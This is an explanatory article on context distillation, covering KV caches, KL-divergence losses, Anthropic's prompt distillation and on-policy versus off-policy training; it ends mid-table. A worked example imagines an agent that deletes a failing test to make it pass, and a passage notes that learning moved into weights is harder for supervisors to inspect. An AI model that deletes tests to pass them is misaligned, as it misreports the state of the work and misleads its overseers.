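# Context distillation: moving what a language model learned in context into its weights

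## Why a language model forgets what it learned during a task

Context distillation trains a language model to behave as it would with a certain text in front of it, even when the text is absent. The text might be a page of instructions, a manual, a set of worked examples, or notes the model wrote during a job. One reason to want such a method is that what today's language models learn during a task usually disappears along with the text of the task, because of how they produce text and where they hold information while they do it.

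### Tokens, weights and context

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Each new token takes a full pass through the network, as Singh explains in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes. The probability of a whole passage x₁, …, xₘ after some earlier text c is the product of the probabilities at each step:

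p(x₁, …, xₘ | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₘ | c, x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

A language model uses these probabilities both to answer a question and to type a command into a terminal. Its weights and its context determine the probabilities.

The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that set how strongly each unit of the network influences the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a long series of adjustments in which the model makes a mistake on an example and an algorithm changes the weights to improve its performance. The first and largest stage, pre-training, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Shorter stages follow, and then the developer releases the model with its weights frozen. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change any of its weights,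 as the online publication Transformer points out in *Teaching AI to learn*.

The context is the text the model can read while it produces an answer: the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents, and what the model has written so far. The context window is the maximum length of the context. A window of 2,048 tokens, the example in *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), holds about three pages. *MosaicKV* (2026) lists Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4 among the models that accept a million tokens.

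Long contexts are expensive, and the reason lies in how earlier text affects later text. In the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, every layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To produce the next token, a layer compares the newest query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the matches into proportions, and averages the values in those proportions. This operation is attention. The keys and values of old tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of computing them again at every step. The store is the KV cache, and its size is

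bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values, and the heads are parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer. Meta's Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. Singh calculates that each token takes 327,680 bytes at two bytes per number. A sequence of 128,000 tokens then needs 42 GB, and a million tokens need 328 GB, more than twice the 140 GB that the weights occupy. Longer contexts also slow generation. *MosaicKV* reports that attention took up 84.7% of the time between tokens at a context of 128,000 tokens, and 97.9% at a million.

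All of this state belongs to one session. After the session ends, the software can delete the cache, and the weights are the same as they were before the session began.

### Learning that lasts as long as the text

A model can still change its behaviour a great deal within a session. After seeing three sentences in an invented notation, it will often write a correct fourth. This is in-context learning, in which the context alone changes the model's behaviour and the weights stay the same. It is fast, since a few examples or a single sentence can be enough.

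Some of the benefit may have little to do with the content of the examples. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, discuss an earlier finding that worked examples help a model even when their labels are random. They attribute this benefit to the format, the set of possible answers and the subject area, which the examples still convey. A context can therefore improve a model's answers without telling it anything true about the question.

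An agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a failing test in a payment service. The agent reads the code and changes a timeout in the settings file, but the test still fails, and several more edits make no difference. The agent then prints the settings that the running program has loaded and finds that the program reads a generated copy of the file. Edits to the original take effect only after someone runs an undocumented build script. The agent starts running the script after every edit, and the work goes quickly for the next hour. The next morning, a new session opens on a related bug. The agent edits the settings file without running the build script, and the test fails as it did before.

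What the agent had learned about the build script was stored in a few lines of its log and the KV cache entries for those lines. While the lines were in context, the model was likely to generate the build command after each edit. The next morning, the model had the same weights but no longer had those lines in its context, so the probability of the command returned to its level after training.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the same difficulty in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*: an agent works in separate sessions, and nothing carries over from one to the next. The common remedy is to have the agent save notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a directory that persists between sessions, in which Claude can create, read, update and delete files. If the agent had saved a note about the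 build script and read it in the morning, it would have avoided the repeated failure.

Notes of this kind work by in-context learning, so they have its drawbacks. The agent has to recognise that something is worth recording, and later find the note and use part of its window to read it. Osmani reports in *Long-running Agents* that performance degrades steadily as the window fills, well before the hard limit, an effect practitioners call context rot. It is disputed how much good notes can achieve and whether learning on the job requires any change to the weights.

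### Learning that changes the weights

The other way to change a model's behaviour is to train it further. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 techniques for adapting a trained model along six dimensions, including what each technique changes and how long the change lasts. Text in the context can be gone after a single request, whereas an update to the weights lasts until somebody replaces it and affects every session that runs on those weights.

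Fine-tuning means training a finished model on additional data. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of the desired output and raises the probability that the model assigns to them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Both methods are slow compared with reading. According to Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, good generalisation from fine-tuning often takes hundreds or thousands of examples, but the debugging agent has only one discovery and one log to learn from.

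Lampinen and colleagues also tested how flexibly a model can use a fact learned through fine-tuning or in context. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, in which some of the names always came before the description. Then they gave the model the description and asked for the name. It scored close to zero because it preferred names that had been targets during training. When the model instead had the entire training set in its context, it was right almost every time. The gap was smaller on a set of related, made-up facts about categories and their properties, probably because other statements in the set supported the reversed conclusion.

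In a third condition, which matters more for context distillation, the researchers had a model read the training data in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, then added this text to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning then did about as well as reading in context on the celebrity questions, and better on many of the category questions. So weights can hold a fact in a form that works in both directions, but training on the bare sentence was a poor way to store it in that form. The facts were synthetic and most of the experiments used one model, so the size of the gap may not carry over to an agent's working knowledge.

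Whether training or in-context learning works better also depends on the amount of data. Chlon and Huang trained one model on examples of air pressure over wing sections and gave another the same examples in context. The trained model did better in every run with 128 designs, but the in-context learner did better in two of three runs with 32 designs.

Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the change to a large table of weights W is the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a B and an A of rank 8 hold 65,536 between them. Afdideh and colleagues class LoRA as a partial, modular update to the weights, which means that a developer can attach and remove it.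 Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can't turn it into a book on a different subject, such as motorcycle repair.

Training a model on something new can damage abilities it already had. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) cites work on it going back to 1989. It happens because all of a model's abilities share one set of weights. Chlon and Huang explain that a full fine-tune opens no new space for what it adds and writes into the bits that already hold the model. This can weaken general reasoning and the safety behaviour that the developer trained in. The usual precaution is replay, which mixes some of the old training data in with the new. The agent in the earlier example, however, lost the build script because no training had ever put it into the weights.

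Researchers have not settled how severe catastrophic forgetting is, but Transformer's description of the loss as "sudden and complete" is too strong for language models in general. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites one comparison in which some models degraded sharply and others barely changed. It also cites a study which concluded that fine-tuning skews a model's inference about which task it has been given but leaves the underlying ability in place. The training method also matters. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning across two model families, with equal or better results on the new task.

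Ordinary distillation trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, usually a larger and more capable one. Developers use it to get much of a big model's ability into one that is cheaper to run, and Bengio and colleagues mention cases where about 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough to fine-tune a highly capable student. They also note that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly improve on the best models. Context distillation also trains a student to imitate a teacher, but the teacher can be the same model as the student, given extra text in its context.

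### Measuring the difference a text makes

Comparing a model that has a text with one that lacks it calls for a measure of how far apart their predictions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · log [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

The divergence is an average over outcomes drawn from P. For each outcome, we divide its probability under P by its probability under Q and take the logarithm. The divergence is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It is large when an outcome that is common under P is nearly impossible under Q. Swapping P and Q generally gives a different number, because the average runs over the outcomes of whichever distribution comes first. For a passage of many tokens, the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so we can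 compute the divergence token by token along passages drawn from P.

Chlon and Huang use this quantity to measure how much any part of a context changes a model's predictions. P is the model's predictions with that part included, and Q is its predictions without it. Using base-two logarithms gives the result in bits. For the debugging agent, the calculation would show how much the lines about the build script affect its next command. Context distillation trains the weights to bring the model's predictions without such lines closer to its predictions with them.

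*RL's Razor* (2025) found that how far fine-tuning shifted a model's outputs, measured by KL divergence, predicted how much the model forgot. The paper fine-tuned a model dozens of times under different settings and measured forgetting as the drop in its scores on established tests of its earlier abilities.

### What would have to work

If someone ran context distillation on the debugging agent every night, the benefit would depend first on what transferred into the weights. The build script is a fact about one code base. The habit of checking which settings a program has actually loaded would help with many others, and a method that stores one of these might miss the other.

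The gains may also not accumulate. An agent that learns on the job through nightly training must still retain the first night's lesson after the hundredth night, and the evidence on forgetting gives some reason to doubt that it would.

Moving what an agent has learned into its weights makes the agent harder to oversee. A supervisor can read the agent's log, see why it runs the script, and correct or delete a wrong note, but can't read a change spread over millions of weights in the same way. The change also means that the model in use is no longer exactly the one its developer tested. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warned that with models that keep learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore".

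## What context distillation is and how the training works

Context distillation uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, has a text in its context, and its weights stay frozen. The other copy, the student, makes its predictions without the text, and training adjusts its weights until those predictions come close to the teacher's. The developer then uses the student without the text. The idea dates from 2021, and *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still defines it in nearly the same way.

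### The loss

The name comes from Anthropic, where Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wrote down the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

C is the fixed context, X is text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and θ is the student's weights. The teacher's distribution comes first, so this is the forward divergence. The student starts out identical to the teacher, so the initial loss measures how much C changes the model's predictions.

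Training sums the divergence over the tokens in a passage. The passage can come from a corpus, or the teacher can write it. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a variant in which the student writes the passage and the teacher's and student's distributions are swapped in the divergence.

Most uses of a model also involve a request. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, give a form of the loss that includes one:

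L(θ) = average over x of KL( p₀(y | C, x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) )

Here x is a request and y is an answer. Training compares the two models only on the requests in that average, so someone has to choose which requests to include. Several of the results below depend on that choice.

The student also never has C in its context during training, so the loss doesn't constrain how it behaves if someone puts C back. *When Context Returns* (2026) found that putting C back can lower the student's performance, at least after on-policy training.

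### One token, worked through

Suppose the debugging agent from the previous section has just edited the settings file, and its next command will start with either "build" or "test". With the log lines about the build script in context, the teacher gives "build" a probability of 0.8 and "test" 0.2. Without those lines, the student gives them 0.3 and 0.7. (The numbers are invented.) The divergence at this token is

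0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.7) = 0.785 − 0.251 = 0.534 nats

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, as the bit goes with base two.

A model computes a score for every token, then converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) show in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that the slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, leaving out a scaling factor called the temperature. For "build" the slope is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, and for "test" it is 0.7 − 0.2 = +0.5. Training moves against the slope, so it raises the score of "build" and lowers the score of "test". If we could apply a step of size one directly to the scores, the student's probability of "build" would rise from 0.30 to 0.54 and the divergence would fall from 0.534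 to 0.150.

The push weakens as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's, and stops when they reach 0.8 and 0.2, so the student also learns the teacher's one-in-five chance of "test". In real training, the update changes the model's weights rather than the scores directly, so it also changes the model's outputs on other inputs.

It would take less computation to sample one word from the teacher and train the student on that word alone. Four times out of five the word is "build", and the slope for "build" is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. The fifth time the word is "test", the slope for "build" is +0.3, and the update wrongly lowers the student's probability of "build". The average slope is still −0.5, but individual updates are much noisier. This is why most versions of context distillation train on the teacher's probabilities, called soft labels, when they are available.

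### Why training on the text itself gives a different result

Fine-tuning the model directly on C, without a teacher, has a different effect from context distillation, as Askell and colleagues show with a counting example. Let C be the list 1, 2, …, 63. A model with this list in its context gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number, then 65, and so on. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that documents tend to look like 1, 2, …, 63. It predicts the next number with very high confidence once a sequence is under way, but it never learns to start at 64 when given an empty context, however long the fine-tuning goes on.

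Fine-tuning on a context C moves the model's overall distribution P(X) towards P(C), while prompting with C makes the model sample from P(X | C), the distribution of text that would follow C. Context distillation trains the model towards P(X | C). For the debugging agent, fine-tuning on the log would mainly make the model better at writing such logs. The useful change is to what the agent does after its next edit, but the log contains only a few examples of that.

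Context distillation differs from ordinary fine-tuning in its training target, though both can use the same text. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) splits a document at a sentence boundary. The teacher gets everything before the split, the student gets none of it, and both predict the next sentence. The student trains on the document's own words, but its target at each word is the teacher's whole probability distribution, which reflects the earlier sentences.

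### Anthropic's fourteen conversations

In 2021, Askell and colleagues wanted a general assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, but their models had not been trained for that role. They used a 4,600-word prompt of 14 fictional conversations in which an assistant behaves well. Two of the researchers had written it without much design. The prompt worked, but it left only about 1,500 of the context window's 8,192 tokens free, and the model had to process it for every conversation. They used distillation to remove the prompt and keep the behaviour.

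The training text was half ordinary pre-training data and half questions and answers from Stack Exchange, with the answers formatted as an assistant's replies. The researchers ran their largest model, with 52 billion parameters (weights), on each passage with the prompt placed before it. At every position, they stored the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens and the combined probability of all the others. They then trained models of every size, from 13 million parameters to 52 billion, to match these probabilities without the prompt. Only the largest student learned from a copy of itself, so the smaller ones were also learning from a bigger model.

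On many of the researchers' tests, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones. In the larger models, distillation and prompting lowered the toxicity of generated text by similar amounts. Both also slightly reduced accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On about two hundred comparisons the researchers wrote, distillation worked better than fine-tuning on the prompt. Much of that advantage disappeared when they also gave the models a short prompt, so some of what distillation added was easy to get without it.

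Contractors talked to two models at a time and chose the more helpful and honest reply. They preferred the prompted model to its distilled version about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence of degradation. At 52 billion parameters, the distilled model won 46% of its comparisons with the fully prompted one, and a model with just one example conversation in its context won 47%. By this measure, distilling fourteen conversations helped about as much as putting one in the context. But the measure was not very sensitive, since the same contractors could barely tell the 52-billion-parameter model from one a quarter of its size.

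Askell and colleagues also suggest repeating distillation over several rounds, though they did not try it. They compare repeated rounds to giving the model a long-term memory or a "pseudo-identity".

### Practice questions and hidden reasoning

Anthropic's version distilled one fixed prompt over general text. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned the idea into a general way to train a model on a task. A developer supplies four things: a source of task inputs, a teacher template, a student template and an answer extractor. With addition as the task, one training example comes about like this:

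1. A program draws a task input, such as two random eight-digit numbers to add. For other tasks, the inputs can come from a pool of unlabelled data, or a language model can write them.
2. The teacher template puts the input into a full prompt, with whatever instructions, explanations and worked examples the developer has. The teacher writes out the addition digit by digit and then gives the sum.
3. The answer extractor deletes the working and keeps the sum.
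4. The student template puts the same input into a short prompt, or leaves it bare. Training moves the student's predictions for the sum towards the teacher's.

Nobody has to supply a correct answer at any point. The teacher's answer is the target whether it is right or wrong.

The extractor lets the method remove reasoning as well as instructions. The teacher computes the sum through intermediate steps, while the student has to produce it directly. Anthropic's method is the special case in which the student template leaves the input unchanged and the extractor keeps everything.

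Soft labels take a lot of memory because they include a probability for each of the model's 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens at every position. Snell and colleagues drew 100 tokens from the teacher's distribution at each position and used their frequencies in place of the full distribution. In the example above, 100 draws would give roughly 80 "build" and 20 "test", which is close enough to train on.

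### What the early experiments transferred

By current standards the models of 2022 were small and weak at learning from context, so the results matter mainly as a record of which kinds of text the method could absorb at all. These are the main scores from Snell and colleagues:

| In the teacher's context only | Measure | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description and four examples | Rouge-L | 9.0 | 34.7 | 43.4 |
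| Four database queries | Exact match, % | 0.3 | 22.1 | 27.7 |
| Eight database queries | Exact match, % | 0.3 | 27.9 | 28.2 |
| Written steps for eight-digit addition | Accuracy, % | 0 | 95 | 93 |

The task descriptions came from ten of the more than 1,600 language tasks in Natural Instructions. The student, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, closed about three quarters of the gap to its teacher on Rouge-L, which scores the overlap in wording between an answer and a reference answer. It also needed 11 times fewer tokens to do the tasks. The student started at only 9.0 because it saw just the bare input, with no indication of the task, so a good part of its gain may have come from learning which task to do rather than learning to do it better.

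The database queries came from SPIDER, a test in which a model translates an English question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Snell and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on the same human-written examples. Fine-tuning reached 13.4% with four examples and 18.9% with eight, about 9 percentage points below distillation in both cases. Distillation also had more training text, because the student practised on many more questions that a model had generated, while fine-tuning used only the four or eight pairs. The debugging agent likewise has only one log, but it can use any amount of computing time to generate practice cases from it.

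Choi, Jo and colleagues (2022) had made a similar comparison a few months earlier in *Prompt Injection*. (The term now usually refers to an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, but they meant putting a prompt into a model's weights.) They also used SPIDER, with the database description as the prompt. A small T5 model scored 57.9% with the description in its context and 14.5% without it. Further training on the description's raw text raised the score without it in context to 16.9%, while distillation raised that score to 36.6%.

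However, training on the raw text of the prompt did better on two other tests, where the prompt was a short task instruction. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 67.7% against 64.5% for distillation. On COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, it scored 64.8% against 62.0%. Choi and colleagues attribute this to poor practice inputs, because the separate model that generated them did badly on tasks whose inputs have several parts. If that is right, distillation depends on good practice inputs, and an agent that distils its own experience will need a way to generate them.

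The addition result is the most striking because the student slightly outscored its teacher without writing out any working. Two ways of fine-tuning on the same 500 worked additions without distillation reached 72% and 61%. But this student was a very small model that only did addition. When Snell and colleagues repeated the experiment with their 11-billion-parameter model, which had many other abilities to keep, accuracy on addition without working rose only from 1% to 17%. They trained it on about six ordinary instruction examples for every addition example, and its score on other instructions stayed the same. Its accuracy on simple word problems rose from 17% to 30%, although it hadn't trained on any, so some of the skill carried over.

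A student can also learn its teacher's errors. In one experiment, the prompt stated a changed fact and instructed the teacher to leave unrelated facts alone. After distillation, the student preferred the new answer on 79% of reworded questions, up from 34%. But on questions about neighbouring facts, whose answers should not have changed, its score fell from 80% to 48%. The teacher itself scored only 58% on these questions. Snell and colleagues expected stronger models to fix this problem. GPT-3 scored 75% on the neighbouring facts with the same prompt, but they could not distil it.

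Developers no longer have to implement context distillation themselves, because Thinking Machines' *Prompt Distillation* documentation includes a ready-made recipe. In it, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters uses a long prompt to label the language of each text, and a copy of the model is then trained to give the same labels without the prompt.

### Distilling more than one context

An agent gathers new experience every day, so a single distillation wouldn't be enough. Snell and colleagues describe three ways to combine several.

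In simultaneous distillation, the developer adds up the losses for all the contexts and trains one student on the total:

L_total = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K

Each context goes in its own teacher prompt, so the contexts don't all have to fit in one window. Snell and colleagues tested this on databases whose descriptions were so long that only four example queries fit in the prompt with them. They kept four examples in the student's context and gave the teacher random sets of four drawn from eight. Training could therefore use more examples than one prompt could hold, and the student's accuracy rose slightly, from 14.2% to 16.2%.

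In sequential distillation, the student trains on one context, and the resulting weights are the starting point for training on the next. This could let new instructions replace old ones. To test this, Snell and colleagues gave each of four classification tasks an index, such as "[0]". The teacher saw the full instructions for a task, and the student saw only the index. Once the student had learned which index went with which task, the researchers shuffled the indices and distilled again.

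They scored the student on each task with the correct new index and with a wrong one. A student that follows the index should do well only with the correct one. In a simple version of the training, where each index appeared only with inputs from its own task, the student averaged 68% with the correct index and 61% with a wrong one. It had learned to recognise the task from the kind of input and made little use of the index. When they mixed the inputs so that every index appeared with inputs from all four tasks, the student scored 70% with the correct index and 16% with a wrong one. The teacher, with full instructions, scored 81%.

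So a later update can overwrite an earlier one, as long as the practice inputs leave the student no easier pattern to learn. There was an exception that doesn't show in the average: on one of the four tasks, the student still scored 44% with the wrong index. The test also replaced the four associations only once, so it doesn't show whether the result would hold for an agent that updates itself a hundred times.

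In recursive distillation, the student from one round becomes the teacher in the next. Snell and colleagues credit this variant to Choi and colleagues, who needed it for prompts longer than the context window. They cut such a prompt into pieces z₁, z₂, …, zₙ and write the process as

f₁ = H(z₁, f), f₂ = H(z₂, f₁), …, fₙ = H(zₙ, fₙ₋₁)

where f is the original model and H is one round of training. The model that takes in the second piece already has the first in its weights, which helps if the second piece makes no sense alone. It also means that anything a student gets wrong in one round becomes part of the teacher in the next, whereas in sequential distillation the teacher can stay the original model throughout. As a demonstration, Choi and colleagues put a Wikipedia article of more than 13,000 tokens into a model, but the evidence that it worked is one conversation that they had picked out.

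### Classical distillation and compressed prompts

Context distillation takes its name and its loss function from knowledge distillation, in which Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to match the output probabilities of a large one, or of a group of networks. Even the probabilities of wrong answers are useful, because they contain information about how the large network generalises. For example, a network is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. On a test of recognising handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one.

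Classical distillation trains a student to match a different model, the teacher, on the same input. In context distillation, the two start with the same weights but only the teacher sees the text, so whatever the student learns comes from the text. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines context distillation as using one model for both roles. But Anthropic has trained students smaller than the teacher, and Thinking Machines note that the two need not be identical. If the teacher is a better model, a gain in the student no longer shows how much of the text moved into the weights.

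Other methods shorten the prompt instead of moving its content into the weights. Mu and colleagues train a model to compress a prompt into the keys and values of one or a few "gist" tokens, which makes it up to 26 times shorter. The software stores these vectors and loads them when the model needs the prompt. Unlike context distillation, this method needs no further training for a new prompt. But the information stays outside the weights, and as Zhong and colleagues point out, somebody has to supply it again for every query.

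*Cartridges* (2025) is a borderline case. It uses a context-distillation loss to train a KV cache for one document. According to *Cartridges++* (2026), which builds on it, training adjusts only the keys and values in the cache, and the model's weights stay frozen. The model therefore answers questions about the document only when the trained cache is loaded.

A trained cache and an adapter both have to be in place to have an effect, and a developer can remove either, but they work differently. A trained cache takes up positions that later tokens attend to, much as a shorter text would, whereas an adapter changes the weights that process every token and takes up no room in the context. *Doc-to-LoRA* and the system of Zhong and colleagues use context distillation to train a second network that produces an adapter from a document in a single pass, so a new document needs no training run of its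 own. On questions about documents, the system of Zhong and colleagues did much better than the same model without the document, but not as well as the model with the document in its context.

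## Training on the teacher's text or on the student's own

In the early experiments on context distillation, the training text came from a corpus or from the teacher. In many methods published in 2026, the student writes it. The source of the text affects which of its own mistakes a student learns to correct, and whether it can learn behaviour that it never shows without the privileged context.

### Two procedures

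In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a model uses to choose what to do next. Training is off-policy when the text comes from another policy, such as the teacher's, and on-policy when the student writes the text itself.

Off-policy context distillation usually works like this:

1. The teacher reads the privileged context C and a request x, and writes an answer y.
2. At each position in y, the software records the teacher's probabilities for the next token.
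3. The student reads x and the same part of y, without C, and computes its own probabilities.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the forward divergence, averaged over the positions.

L_off(θ) = average over y ~ p₀(· | C, x) of (1/|y|) Σₜ KL( p₀(· | C, x, y_<t) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y_<t) )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and y_<t is the part of it before token t. The teacher can write all the answers in advance, and the developer can reuse them.

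The usual on-policy procedure has the two models swap jobs:

1. The student reads x, without C, and writes an answer y.
2. The teacher reads C, x and the student's answer. It writes nothing, but at each position it computes how likely it would have made every possible next token.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the reverse divergence, averaged over the positions.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

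L_on(θ) = average over y ~ p_θ(· | x) of (1/|y|) Σₜ KL( p_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p₀(· | C, x, y_<t) )

The two losses differ in who writes the text and in the direction of the divergence. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, point out that these are separate choices. They are usually paired because the forward divergence between whole passages splits into forward divergences at each token of the teacher's text, and the reverse divergence splits the same way along the student's text. But when the software has full probabilities at every position, it can compute either divergence on either text.

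On-policy training takes more compute because the student has to keep writing new answers. A compromise that takes less is to have the student write all its answers once, before training starts. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that this sometimes gave better accuracy than having the student write new answers during training.

### Two good plans and one bad one

Suppose an agent has to make a failing test pass and has three plans: correct a timeout in the settings, correct it in the code, or delete the test. With its notes in context, the teacher gives the two good plans a probability of 0.495 each and the bad one 0.01. Neither of two students matches this exactly:

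| | Fix settings | Fix code | Delete test | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Student A | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Student B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The forward divergence weights each plan by the teacher's probability:

A: 2 × 0.495 × ln(0.495 / 0.35) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.30) = 0.343 − 0.034 = 0.31

B: 0.495 × ln(0.495 / 0.98) + 0.495 × ln(0.495 / 0.01) + 0 = −0.338 + 1.931 = 1.59

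Student B pays heavily for neglecting a plan that the teacher chooses half the time. Student A's habit of deleting tests hardly counts, because the teacher rarely deletes one. The reverse divergence weights each plan by the student's probability:

A: 2 × 0.35 × ln(0.35 / 0.495) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.01) = −0.243 + 1.020 = 0.78

B: 0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.495) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.495) + 0 = 0.669 − 0.039 = 0.63

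So forward KL is lower for A, and reverse KL is lower for B. As an agent, A would delete the test in three jobs out of ten and B in one out of a hundred, so B is clearly safer for unattended work. But B has almost lost the second good plan, so it has little else to try when the first one doesn't suit the job.

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses the standard terms "mode-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL, where a mode is a peak in the teacher's distribution. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that reverse KL also tends to make the student's choices less varied than the teacher's. In theory, this tendency disappears when the teacher gives all the options nearly equal probability.

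The direction also changes how fast a student learns. As the previous section explained, the slope of the forward divergence with respect to a token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Piskorz and colleagues give the slope for the reverse divergence as

p_θ(v) × [ ln( p_θ(v) / p₀(v) ) − KL( p_θ ‖ p₀ ) ]

For student B's neglected plan, the slope of forward KL is 0.01 − 0.495 = −0.485. The slope of reverse KL is 0.01 × (−3.90 − 0.63) = −0.045, so it pushes the plan's probability up about eleven times more weakly. For student A's bad plan, the forward slope is 0.29 and the reverse slope is 0.79. Training with reverse KL therefore removes bad behavior quickly but is slow to add good behavior that the student lacks.

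### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The main argument for on-policy training is older than language models. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied programs that learn by imitating an expert, for example at steering a car in a racing game. A program that trains only on the expert's driving sees only the situations an expert gets into. After its first mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never faced, so it hasn't learned what to do and is likely to make another mistake.

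Suppose a student makes a mistake 1% of the time in familiar situations, and that after its first mistake it gets every later step wrong. Over 50 steps it makes about 11 mistakes on average. If it could recover immediately after each mistake, it would average 0.5. For an error rate of ε and a task of T steps, the average number of mistakes can grow as T²ε without recovery, but only as Tε with quick recovery.

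Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and adds the answers to the training data. This lowers the bound to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong move can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. u is small if the expert can recover within a few steps, but if the mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

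In on-policy context distillation, the teacher takes the expert's role. For example, the debugging agent's log explains that edits have no effect until the agent runs the build script. With the log in context, the teacher runs the script after every edit, so its text rarely includes a test that fails because the script wasn't run. The student's own text does include such failures. Given that text and the log, the teacher assigns a high probability to the build command at that point, so the student can learn to recover.

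It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that querying the expert doesn't help in the worst case. Many experiments have found DAgger-like methods better than plain imitation, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that these experiments typically did not isolate the effect of the loss function.

### On-Policy Context Distillation

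*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, which Tianzhu Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in February 2026, compared the two procedures on notes that models wrote about their own work. The paper calls its method OPCD. The tasks were mathematics problems and two small text games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3-by-3 grid with two holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. The researchers withheld some of the games' rules, so the models had to infer them by playing.

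To make the notes for mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B solved a problem, reread its solution without seeing the correct answer, and wrote a list of general lessons. The software added these to the lessons from earlier problems, up to 30 problems. Ten such runs gave 300 sets of notes, one after each problem. One lesson was that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder after division by 9. Some notes were inaccurate, such as a published example from Frozen Lake that calls the holes walls.

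The model did better with written notes of lessons in its context than with the raw earlier solutions. The solutions lowered its accuracy on validation problems from 75.1% to 70.5%, while the notes raised it to 77.4%.

The researchers then trained students for 50 steps on new problems, with a frozen teacher of the same size that had the notes in context. They also distilled system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for medical questions and for spotting hate speech. These are accuracies in per cent, using the notes that scored best on separate validation problems and, for the system prompts, the smallest model tested:

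| Task and model | No added text | Text in context | Off-policy | OPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
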